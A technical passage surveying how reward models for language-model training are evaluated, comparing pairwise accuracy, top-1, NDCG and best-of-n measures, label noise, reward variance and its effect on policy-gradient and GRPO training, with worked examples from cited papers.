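The top of the ranking matters in training too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analysed the policy that maximises the usual objective of reward minus a KL penalty. They assumed that the true rewards of the starting policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model only rearranges these values. If t(u) is the true reward of a response that the reward model scores u, the optimised policy's average true reward is

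∫ t(u) · exp(u/β) du / ( β · (exp(1/β) − 1) )

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The exponential gives high scores most of the weight. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of the scores carries 63% of it.

In one analysis, a reward model that correctly ordered only the best 10% of responses quickly approached the optimal result as the KL divergence grew. If that model ranked the other 90% in reverse order, its pairwise accuracy would be 19%. A model that instead reversed the top half would have an accuracy of 75%, but very strong optimisation against it would lead to responses of median quality, no better than the starting policy's average. The analysis assumes that equally good responses always get equal scores, which isn't true of real reward models, so it shows which errors can matter most but not how common they are.

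### Measures that use the whole list

Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the reward model gives the best of several candidates its highest score. RewardBench 2 uses it with four candidates, and some mathematics benchmarks have a similar design. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, reports it alongside pairwise accuracy and notes that it is stricter, because a single ranking error fails the whole item. If a reward model scored the best response above each of three others 90% of the time, independently, it would pass only 0.9³, or about 73%, of four-candidate items. Top-1 accuracy doesn't distinguish between choosing the second-best response and choosing the worst.

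Kendall's tau also counts pairs:

τ = (correct pairs − wrong pairs) / all pairs

Without ties this equals 2 × accuracy − 1. It is accuracy on a different scale, and it has the same weakness.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from search-engine research, gives more weight to the top of a ranking. Each response has a gain, which here is the number of other responses it is truly better than. The formula divides each gain by log₂(position + 1), adds up the results, and divides the total by the total for a perfect ranking. A response's gain therefore counts in full in first place, 63% in second and 29% in tenth.

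A more direct measure takes the true reward of the response the model picks and compares it with a random choice:

best-of-n gain = (reward of the pick − average reward) / (highest reward − average reward)

The measures judge C and D very differently:

| Measure | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 80% | 20% |
| Kendall's tau | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| NDCG | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 0% | 100% |
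| Best-of-10 gain | −1 | 1 |

Even NDCG, which favours the top, barely separates a reward model that returns the worst response from one that returns the best.

PPE, Frick and colleagues' benchmark, tests how well reward models select responses from lists of many sizes. It has 2,555 prompts from five test sets with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Each prompt comes with 32 responses from one of four language models. The researchers dropped most of the prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, since such prompts reveal little about the reward model or make it easy to succeed by luck.

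A best-of-k curve then shows how often the reward model's pick is correct as k rises from 1 to 32. Write S for a random set of k responses, r(s) for the reward model's score and g(s) for correctness, which is 1 or 0. The height of the curve at k is

E( g( the response s in S with the highest r(s) ) )

with the average taken over random sets. Frick and colleagues reduce each curve to three numbers: its highest point, its value at k = 32, and the average squared gap between the pick's correctness and that of the best response available. Because correctness is 1 or 0, the last number is simply how often a correct response was available and the reward model chose a wrong one.

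If the end value is lower than the highest point, the reward model does worse when it has more responses to choose from, as C does. Frick and colleagues saw this with many reward models on the coding problems. In their DPO experiment, however, accuracy predicted the quality of the trained policies better than these numbers did. They suggest the numbers may be more useful for training methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation.

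### Five responses instead of two

Wen and colleagues tested whether longer lists of responses make a better test. They used the ten reward models with corrupted labels, sampled five responses per prompt, and calculated several measures of agreement with the gold model. They repeated the sampling 64 times and averaged the results. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each measure and the gold reward the optimised policy achieved.

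| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, all ten pairs among five responses | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| NDCG | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Best-of-5 gain | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Chatterjee's ξ | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Every measure on five responses beat accuracy on two, except calibration error, which measures how closely a reward model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The gains are small, and at least half of even the largest comes from having more pairs, since plain accuracy rises to 0.656 and 0.671 when it is computed over all ten pairs.

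The differences among the five-response measures mean little. Kendall's tau and accuracy over the same pairs contain the same information, so the differences of 0.009 and 0.015 between their correlations must come from sampling or from the handling of ties. Chatterjee's ξ, which measures how closely one ranking depends on another in either direction, has the highest correlations. It gives a perfectly reversed ranking the same value as a perfect one, and it also gives C and D the same value. It can only work here because all ten reward models broadly agree.

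Sorting five responses by pairwise comparison also takes about seven comparisons, enough to label seven ordinary pairs. Wen and colleagues therefore fixed the number of comparisons. They also simulated annotators who make mistakes, using the Bradley–Terry formula so that an annotator chose correctly 88% of the time when one response's gold score was 1 higher than the other's. For best-of-n, more responses per prompt still helped, but when comparisons were few the benefit soon faded as the lists grew. For PPO, more responses gave no significant advantage. On this evidence, a developer with a limited labelling budget has little reason to prefer long lists.

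This seems hard to reconcile with C and D, but the flipped training labels probably made the errors in the experiment mostly random. Suppose that true rewards follow a normal distribution and that the reward model adds independent, normally distributed noise to them. Accuracy a then determines how well best-of-n works. For any n, it achieves on average a share

sin( π · (a − ½) )

of the improvement a perfect reward model would bring. At 80% accuracy the share is 81%, and at 90% it is 95%. C also has 80% accuracy, but its best-of-10 gain is −1. Accuracy says almost everything about a reward model whose errors are random and very little about one that consistently overrates a particular kind of bad response.

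Five responses are also too few to test the part of the ranking that mattered most. Wen and colleagues used best-of-1,280, so the winning response typically came from the top thousandth of the policy's responses by reward-model score. A random set of five includes such a response about once in 200 prompts. If a reward model fails only in that top thousandth, a five-response test will rarely show it, whichever formula summarises the results. The experiment is good evidence that changing the formula gains little when errors are random, but it doesn't show that long lists are useless for finding systematic errors.

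### Wrong labels and the highest reachable score

All these measures assume that the labels are right. Suppose a share p of them is wrong, independently of the reward model's own errors. The model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so a model with true accuracy a gets a measured accuracy of

a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p

At p = 0.25, a reward model with 90% true accuracy scores 70%, one with 80% scores 65%, and a perfect one scores 75%. The ranking stays the same, but the 90% model's lead over the 80% model shrinks from 10 points to 5. Benchmarks test both models on the same pairs, and the two models still disagree on as many of those pairs as before, so detecting the smaller lead takes about four times as many pairs.

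The rate at which annotators agree gives an estimate of p. If two annotators make independent errors at rate p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p². *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites earlier work in which annotators agreed 73% of the time on general instructions. That implies p is about 16%, so a perfect reward model tested on single labels would score about 84%. Taking the majority of three such annotators would cut the error rate to about 7% and raise that score to about 93%.

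*TripScore* (2025) applies this kind of correction to travel plans, with three possible verdicts instead of two. Its annotators agreed with each other on 71.7% of comparisons, which implies that each was right about 84% of the time. A model that agreed with them 60.3% of the time would then have a true accuracy of about 69%. The 84% estimate also implies that all three annotators should agree on close to 59% of comparisons, the rate observed.

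A group of language models acting as judges had the highest accuracy on PPE's Chatbot Arena votes, at 68.6%. That may be close to the highest accuracy possible on those votes or well below it. Voters on a public website may be less consistent than trained annotators, but one vote per pair isn't enough to measure how often two voters would agree.

The ceiling also depends on what people are comparing. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) found that individual listeners agreed with a clear majority about which of two speech clips sounded better 88.7% of the time for a collection with many audible faults, 83.6% for a cleaner one and 76.4% for four commercial systems. When the researchers split the fifteen listeners for each commercial pair into random halves, the two majorities agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. In graphic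 design, *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) estimates a ceiling of 74.1% for a single professional designer, while a small model trained on the designers' rankings reached 61.1%. Neither study concerns text, but language models' responses may also become harder for people to tell apart as the models improve.

Some published agreement figures are too high to use for this purpose. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each text comparison and reported a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Before calculating it, they kept only the three judgements that agreed best on each comparison and discarded comparisons on which even those three differed widely. The figure therefore describes the cleaned dataset, and a randomly chosen pair of annotators would agree less.

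Wrong labels are also not spread evenly across pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, and describes this as more realistic than random flips. Such mistakes can hide real differences between reward models. Suppose half the pairs are clear and correctly labelled, and the other half are so close that their labels are coin tosses. Overall p is again 25%. Two reward models judge every clear pair correctly, but one is right on 80% of the close pairs and the other on 60%. Their true accuracies are 90% and 80%, as before, but now both have a measured accuracy of 75%. Best-of-n depends most on these close judgements, because it has to choose among a policy's best responses.

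Mistakes that a reward model shares with the annotators raise its measured accuracy. If annotators tend to pick the longer answer even when it is worse, a reward model that makes the same choice is marked correct on those pairs.

### Ties, strength and disagreement

A binary label cannot record a tie. Reward models almost never give two different responses the same score, so under the formal definition of accuracy they would get nearly every tie wrong. Frick and colleagues leave out votes in which the user chose "tie". Wang and colleagues average their annotators' judgements and round to the nearest whole number. They keep comparisons that round to zero in the published dataset but exclude them from the training data for their reward models.

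Pairwise accuracy leaves out ties, so it never penalises a reward model for strongly preferring one good answer to another. The Ties section of RewardBench 2 does penalise this. Malik and colleagues designed it partly because such preferences can push a policy in training towards a narrower range of correct answers. The reward model with the highest overall score in their paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 81.2 on Ties, while another with a lower overall score reached 90.6.

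A count of correct pairs also leaves out how strongly annotators preferred one response to the other. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to rate this on a six-step scale, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better". For general, scientific and coding prompts, which one contractor handled, the combined judgements clustered around "better" for one response or the other. For non-English prompts, which a second contractor handled, they clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained annotators differently, or that the non-English prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality.

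Even a large number of binary votes can't fully replace such ratings. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, add a noise level q to the Bradley–Terry formula, which may differ from prompt to prompt:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( (r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / q(x) )

Doubling both the difference in quality and the noise leaves the probability of preferring the better response unchanged. A 60–40 split may therefore mean a small difference that people judge carefully or a large one that they judge carelessly. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with a variant of DPO that uses ratings of preference strength, a learned noise level and a correction for length. It beat a policy trained with ordinary DPO on 68% and 65% of prompts in two test sets, counting ties as partial wins. A reward model judged the responses,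 and the method changes three things at once, so these figures don't isolate the value of recording preference strength.

The correction for wrong labels also assumes that each pair has a right answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that traces disagreement to ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and differing values, and evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some annotators may have only a weak preference, or none until asked. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that some preferences remained ill-defined even with structured annotation guidelines. Where people differ for good reasons, a higher score on the majority's labels means only that the reward model predicts the majority's choices better.

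Noise in the training labels can also change a reward model without changing its accuracy. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found that flipping training labels left accuracy unaffected up to a point, and examined the models' confidence to explain why. If everyone would judge a pair the same way and a share p of the labels is flipped, the training loss is lowest when the two scores differ by log((1 − p)/p). This difference is 2.9 at p = 5% but only 1.1 at p = 25%. The better response still scores higher in both cases, so the pair counts as correct.

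## Why the distance between scores affects how fast a model learns

Shrinking the gap between two scores without changing their order leaves accuracy unchanged but can slow policy-gradient training. A reward model can therefore rank every response correctly and still make the policy learn slowly, if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues examine this problem with proofs and training runs in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*

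### Reward variance and the size of an update

Their central quantity is reward variance. For a policy π and a prompt x, it is the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's average score r̄(x):

Var = E( (r(x, y) − r̄(x))² ) = ½ · E( (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))² )

Here y and y′ are two responses drawn independently from the policy. The second form is half the expected squared difference between their scores, so it measures how far apart the reward model scores the responses the policy generates. The same reward model's scores can have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another.

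Suppose a policy produces only two responses to a prompt, A and B, each with probability one half, and A is truly better. One reward model scores A 0.01 above B, and another scores it 1 above B. Both have 100% accuracy. The variance of the reward is half the average squared difference between two independent draws, and the draws differ half the time, so the variances are ½ · ½ · 0.01² = 0.000025 and ½ · ½ · 1² = 0.25.

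A language model computes numbers called logits and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function. In the simplest case, a "tabular" policy, every complete response has its own adjustable logit. The gradient of the average score with respect to the logit of response y is then

π(y|x) · (r(x, y) − r̄(x))

A response contributes little to the gradient if it is improbable, however high its score, or if its score is close to the average. For response A, the gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under the reward model with the wide gap and 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 under the one with the narrow gap. Without a KL penalty, raising A's probability from 50% to 90% takes 6.6 units of training time with the wide gap and 664 with the narrow one.

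With a KL penalty, the gap between scores also affects where training ends. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy almost always writes A under the wide gap but does so only 55% of the time under the narrow one, so even unlimited training with the narrow gap would achieve little.

Real language models write one token at a time and share their parameters across all responses. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that a low variance makes the gradient small for them too. For scores between −1 and 1,

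size of the gradient ≤ 6 · L · J · Var^(1/3)

where L is the maximum length of a response and J measures how strongly the logits react to changes in the parameters. The proof picks a cutoff c. Responses that score within c of the average contribute at most 2LJc to the gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, all other responses together have a probability of at most Var/c², so they contribute at most 4LJ · Var/c². Setting c = Var^(1/3) and adding the two gives the bound.

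The same paper shows that PPO also has this problem. Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't solve it. Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so prompts with nearly equal scores still contribute little compared with the others. Razin and colleagues tested this on seven text-generation datasets with GPT-2 and T5, two older language models. Three of the datasets had many prompts on which the rewards were poor and barely varied, and reinforcement learning did little to improve them. Supervised training on good responses beforehand helped. On some datasets, doing this with 1% of the inputs led to 96% of the reward reached by using all of them.

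### Three theorems about training time

The 2025 paper uses the bound on the gradient to derive results about how long training takes. Its theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses.

One theorem gives a minimum training time. If t is the time until the average reward on some prompt has risen by γ, then

t ≥ C · (average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3)

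C = min( 1 − exp(−γ/9), 1 − exp(−7/(3β)) ) / (8L²J²)

The variance is measured on the reward model's scores under the starting policy, but the result applies to the rise of any reward, including the true one. Razin and colleagues show that a low variance also limits how fast the variance itself can increase, so the gradient can't grow quickly. Without this limit, a small gradient at the start wouldn't be enough to prove that the reward rises slowly.

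In the example with A and B, the variances differ by a factor of 10,000, so the minimum times differ by a factor of 10,000^(1/3), or about 21.5. For tabular policies, the paper proves a stronger bound with exponent −1/2. That gives a factor of 100, which matches the ratio of the exact times, 6.6 and 664.

The theorem describes how the minimum training time grows as the variance falls, but it can't predict the length of a real run. With responses of up to 512 tokens, as in the paper's experiments, 8L² is about 2.1 million, so the bound is tiny unless the variance is extremely low. Because the theorem gives only a minimum time, a high variance doesn't guarantee fast training. *MMR1* (2025) proves part of the converse for a basic policy-gradient method: the expected improvement per update is at least proportional to the reward variance. However, that improvement is in the score used for training,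 which may differ from the true reward.

Another theorem compares an accurate reward model with an inaccurate one, for tabular policies. For any number T, however large, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which raising the true reward by γ takes at least

2 · |S| · (1 − exp(−γ/2)) · T

where |S| is the number of training prompts. To build one, squeeze all the scores into an interval of width 1/T and keep them in the right order. There is also a reward model that orders at most a share 2/N of the pairs correctly, where N is the number of possible responses, and needs at most

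4 · |S| / (1 − ρ)⁴ · ( 1/π₀(y\*|x) − 1/ρ )

provided the KL penalty is small. Here y\* is a response whose true reward exceeds the starting average by more than γ, and ρ is a probability of writing y\* that would secure the gain even if every other response were as bad as possible. This reward model scores y\* far above everything else and gets every other pair wrong.

Reward model D from the ten-response example, which ranked the best response first and reversed the other nine, has exactly this order, and its accuracy of 20% is 2/N for N = 10. Suppose that D gives the best response a score of 1 and the others scores from 0.001 to 0.009, and that a perfectly accurate but flat reward model gives the ten responses scores from 0.001 to 0.010. For a tabular policy without a KL penalty, the true reward g rises at the rate

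Σ π(y|x)² · (g(x, y) − ḡ(x)) · (r(x, y) − r̄(x))

where the sum runs over all responses. If the ten responses start out equally probable, the true reward initially rises about 54 times as fast with D. The formula also shows why. With n equally probable responses, it reduces to

(1/n) · correlation(g, r) · sd(g) · sd(r)

where sd is the standard deviation. The flat model's scores correlate perfectly with the true reward but have a standard deviation of only 0.003. D's scores have a correlation of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.30. D has about half the correlation but roughly 100 times the spread.

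The full version of the theorem covers almost any two accuracy levels. At nearly every level, some reward models train a language model quickly and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't imply that accurate reward models are bad for training. The guarantee of fast training, unlike the guarantee of slow training, means little for real language models. It depends on 1/π₀(y\*|x), which is huge because a model has only a tiny probability of writing one particular response of several hundred tokens.

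The last theorem shows that the better reward model depends on the policy, which a ranking that ignores the policy can't capture. If y₁ and y₂ are two good responses, one reward model can give y₁ a score of 1 and every other response −1, and another can do the same for y₂. Some policies generate y₁ with reasonable probability but y₂ with probability at most 1/T². For these policies, the first reward model brings a given improvement within a fixed time, while the second needs time proportional to T. The result is reversed for policies that favour y₂, even if all the policies start with the same average true reward.

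### Why multiplying the scores is not enough

Multiplying every score by 100 raises the reward variance by a factor of 10,000. If a reward model is flat everywhere, this fixes the slow learning. The flat model in the ten-response example would then have scores from 0.1 to 1.0, and a language model would learn faster from it than from D.

Multiplying the scores helps less when a reward model uses most of its range for improbable responses. Suppose A and B score 0.01 and 0, and a third response C, which the policy writes once in a million times, scores 1. The reward variance is only about 0.000026. Multiplying by 100 puts A and B a full point apart, but it also raises C's score to 100. When the policy writes C, the resulting update is about 200 times as large as a typical one, so the developer may need a smaller learning rate to keep training stable, and that would offset the gain. If the scores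 have to stay within a fixed range, as the theorems assume, the developer can't multiply them at all.

Multiplying the rewards to enlarge a small gradient also enlarges the noise. Training estimates the gradient from a few responses per prompt, so if the true gradient is close to zero, most of the estimate is chance. Razin and colleagues tried multiplying the rewards in preliminary experiments and found that it didn't change their results. They suggest more sophisticated scaling, more responses per prompt, or training reward models to keep larger margins between responses, but leave open which method is best. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) takes up that question and aims to speed up training with a given reward model by raising the variance of its rewards.

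Extra variance helps only if it carries information about quality. *ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to the rewards and cites the theorem on minimum training time, adding the variance of the noise to the reward variance. But a higher variance only lowers the theorem's minimum; it does not guarantee faster training. Zero-mean noise drawn independently for each response leaves the exact gradient of the average score unchanged. The steadier training reported in the paper must therefore have another cause, such as the way the noise interacts with sampling or normalisation.

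### An accurate but flat reward model in practice

For the policy in their main experiment, Razin and colleagues took Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and first gave it supervised training on 10,000 examples. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with responses from various language models. The researchers used ArmoRM as the gold reward and relabelled all the response pairs with it. They trained the reward models on about 33,000 prompts and used the remaining 8,284 to train the policy with RLOO.

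The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy pairs, written by the starting policy, and off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by multiplying the gold reward's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This keeps the responses to every prompt in the right order, but on half of the prompts it leaves their scores very close together.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
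|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Accurate but flat | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

To make the variances comparable, the researchers sampled ten responses to each of 500 prompts and rescaled each reward model's 5,000 scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The total variance is therefore 1, and the reward variance in the table is roughly the share that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. For the gold reward, this share is about a quarter. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which don't affect which response the policy learns to prefer.

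As predicted, the accurate but flat reward model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. Early in training, one of the trained reward models even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself did. But with longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate reward models and could then fall, a decline called overoptimisation. Accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

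Of the five reward models, the one trained only on off-policy pairs had the highest off-policy accuracy and the lowest on-policy accuracy. A developer who chose by accuracy on UltraFeedback's own pairs would therefore have picked it. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind trained language models poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation.

### How strong the correlations are

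The researchers then compared each property with the rise in the gold reward after one epoch. In their software, an epoch covers half of the prompts, so this is an early measurement. They repeated the experiment with the smaller Pythia-1B in four versions. The table gives the Pearson correlations. The combined measure is the average of reward variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both kinds of pairs.

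| Experiment | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, scores scaled by their variance within prompts | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, supervised training on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, a different gold reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |

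The correlation for reward variance was 0.83 in one experiment and between 0.26 and 0.41 in the other four. The combined measure did better in all five. This fits the formula for the ten responses, in which the rate of improvement depends on agreement with the true reward multiplied by spread.

The Spearman coefficients that the paper also reports are consistent with a sample of six reward models, presumably the five trained ones and the flat one. With six models, Fisher's transformation gives a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.83. The interval for the negative correlation for off-policy accuracy is −0.93 to 0.52.

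Comparing the five trained reward models also can't separate the effect of reward variance from that of on-policy accuracy, because the two rise together almost perfectly across these models in the main experiment, with a correlation of 0.999. The evidence that variance matters independently of accuracy comes from the flat reward model, which the researchers built for this purpose. Its scores are almost constant on half of the prompts, so training with it is much like training with the gold reward on the other half alone, and slower progress is expected. Razin and colleagues report that changing the share of flattened prompts or the shrinking factor made no significant difference to the trends. The experiment confirms that flat scores slow training, but it can't show how often ordinarily trained reward models are both accurate and flat.

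The choice of scale also affects the comparison. Training on pairs leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt. If these constants differ a lot between prompts, they account for much of the total variance, and dividing by the overall standard deviation shrinks the differences within each prompt. A low reward variance in the paper's sense can therefore come from these constants. This may partly explain why the model at first learned more slowly from the gold reward, which had a variance of 0.256, than from a less accurate reward model. The third row of the table shows the result on another scale, which gives all reward models the same average variance within prompts during training. The correlation between the original variance figures and the rise in the gold reward fell from 0.41 to 0.28, a change too small to interpret with so few reward models.

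### Public reward models on six policies

Razin and colleagues also experimented with four reward models published by other developers, chosen for their wide range of RewardBench scores. They used each to train six policies for one pass over the prompts. The table gives the rise in the gold reward, averaged over three runs. The policies without "Instruct" in their names had supervised training on UltraFeedback first.

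| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (RewardBench 90.9) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

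The best reward model depends on the policy. GRM-Gemma-2-2B was clearly better than GRM-Llama-3.2-3B on Pythia-1B but clearly worse on Pythia-2.8B, even though the two policies belong to the same family. Some other differences, including all of those on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, are no larger than the variation between runs. The general pattern is consistent with Malik and colleagues' advice to consider the policy's lineage.

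These results also support accuracy more than the paper's title suggests. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which has the highest RewardBench score, gave the best result on four of the six policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance on all six and raised its own score the most, but it is inaccurate and came last on four of them. Calculated for each policy from the paper's figures, the correlation between reward variance and the rise in the gold reward ranges from −0.56 to 0.23. The correlation between on-policy accuracy and the same rise ranges from 0.28 to 0.93 and is higher on every policy. Accuracy was therefore the better guide among these four reward models, none of which had a reward variance anywhere near as low as the artificial one's. But four is a very small sample, and much of the contrast is due to RM-Gemma-2B.

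### Whether GRPO removes the problem

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and rescales their scores within the group:

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − group average) / (standard deviation of the group)

The advantage determines how much the update raises or lowers the response's probability. If a reward model's scores for one prompt are all multiplied by 0.001, their differences from the average and their standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so the advantages stay the same. GRPO should therefore learn almost as well from the accurate but flat reward model as from the gold reward.

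*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* credits Razin and colleagues with showing that low variance slows down GRPO, but they compared high and low variance using RLOO. They used GRPO only with the four public reward models, on three policies. The best reward model again varied between policies, although on Llama-3.2-1B the differences between the four were within the variation between runs.

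For both methods, the researchers drew two responses per prompt. With RLOO, the advantage of each response is its score minus the other's, so a gap of 1 counts 100 times as much as a gap of 0.01. With GRPO, it is +1 for the higher score and −1 for the lower, whatever the gap. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. Apart from any influence of the KL penalty, distances between scores therefore had no effect on the GRPO runs, so differences between policies in those runs can't be due to low reward variance slowing the updates. Training with RM-Gemma-2B still raised the score used for training the most on all three policies, as it had with RLOO. A likely reason is that more of RM-Gemma-2B's total variance lies within prompts, so moving to its preferred responses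 brings a larger rise on the common scale. The same effect probably accounts for some of the 0.98 correlation in the main experiment between reward variance and the rise in the score used for training.

With groups of two, GRPO makes training depend on the reward model's on-policy accuracy, which is how often it correctly orders two of the policy's own responses. Close pairs count as much as clear ones, and reward models are most likely to get close pairs wrong. Larger groups retain some information about the distances between scores within the group, but a prompt with large score differences still gets the same total weight as a prompt with tiny ones.

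Dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's scores, as GRPO does, is a disadvantage when small differences between scores are mostly noise. Suppose a reward model's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On a prompt where the responses' true scores have a standard deviation of 1, 99% of the variance reflects real differences in quality. If the true standard deviation is 0.05, only 20% does, yet GRPO gives both prompts equal weight. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, with other factors fixed, the smallest possible error in GRPO's estimate of a prompt's gradient is inversely proportional to the reward variance. In image generation, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) and *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) both describe reward models that give nearly equal scores to all images for a prompt. According to both papers, the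 division magnifies these small differences, so the scores keep rising while the images get worse.

When responses are scored only as right or wrong, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores changes how much each prompt counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for large groups, a prompt on which the policy succeeds with probability p gets a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)). A prompt with a 1% success rate therefore counts about five times as much as one with a 50% success rate. If every response in the group has the same score, all the advantages are zero and dividing doesn't help. In one training run with a 7-billion-parameter policy, *PAPO* (2026) found that the share of samples without any signal rose from about 40% to 69% as the policy improved.

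*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) provides the most direct test for learned reward models, running GRPO with and without the division. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, omitting the division improved both the quality and the diversity of the policy's responses. With sparse, noise-free rewards, it made little difference. The paper concludes that dividing helps when score differences are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together.

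## Which scoring errors harm training and which do not

Pairwise accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair as one mistake, but in policy-gradient training some mistakes pull the policy towards bad responses, many change almost nothing, and a few speed up learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang et al., 2026) distinguishes these kinds of mistake by working out which responses gain probability during training.

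### How a score moves probability

Their analysis covers a single prompt and a simplified policy called a linear softmax. Each response y has a fixed feature vector φ(y), and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the policy's adjustable parameters. Write A(y) for the response's score minus the policy's current average score. Training then changes the logit of y at the rate

π(y) · A(y) · ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

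where the sum runs over all other responses z. The first term is the response's own pull. The second is spillover: if y and z have similar features, their inner product is positive, and whatever raises z's logit raises y's as well.

In the simplest case all feature vectors have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other. There is no spillover, as with the tabular policies of the previous section, and the pull is just π(y) · A(y). A rising logit doesn't guarantee a rising probability, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. The probability of y changes at the rate

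π(y) · ( pull of y − average pull )

with the average weighted by probability, so a response gains only if its pull is above average.

Many errors are harmless, or "benign" in the paper's term. Suppose the policy's average score is 0 and the reward model scores two poor responses −1 and −2, giving the worse one the higher score. This lowers accuracy, but both responses have a negative pull, so neither attracts probability. Errors on responses the policy almost never writes are also benign, at least at first, because those responses have almost no pull.

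### A mediocre response that holds up training

Scoring errors can even help training. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, whose true rewards are 1 (best), 0.8 (mediocre) and −1 (bad). One policy trains on the true reward, and another trains on a reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response −1. The table shows each policy's first update.

| | Best | Mediocre | Bad |
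|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 5% | 65% | 30% |
| **True reward** (average 0.27) | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Score minus average | 0.73 | 0.53 | −1.27 |
| Pull | 0.037 | 0.345 | −0.381 |
| Change in probability per unit of time | −0.004 | +0.151 | −0.148 |
| **Reward model's score** (average −0.90) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Score minus average | 1.90 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Pull | 0.095 | −0.065 | −0.030 |
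| Change in probability per unit of time | +0.007 | −0.012 | +0.005 |

Under the true reward, the best response loses probability from the first step. It has the largest advantage of the three, but the policy writes the mediocre response 13 times as often, so training pushes the mediocre response up about nine times as strongly. In a numerical solution, the best response falls to about 1.2% while the mediocre one rises above 98%. The policy then writes almost nothing else, which leaves little difference between responses to learn from, and the best response takes about 550 units of time to reach 90%. When the mediocre response is scored below its true reward, the best response reaches 90% in 12 to 13 units.

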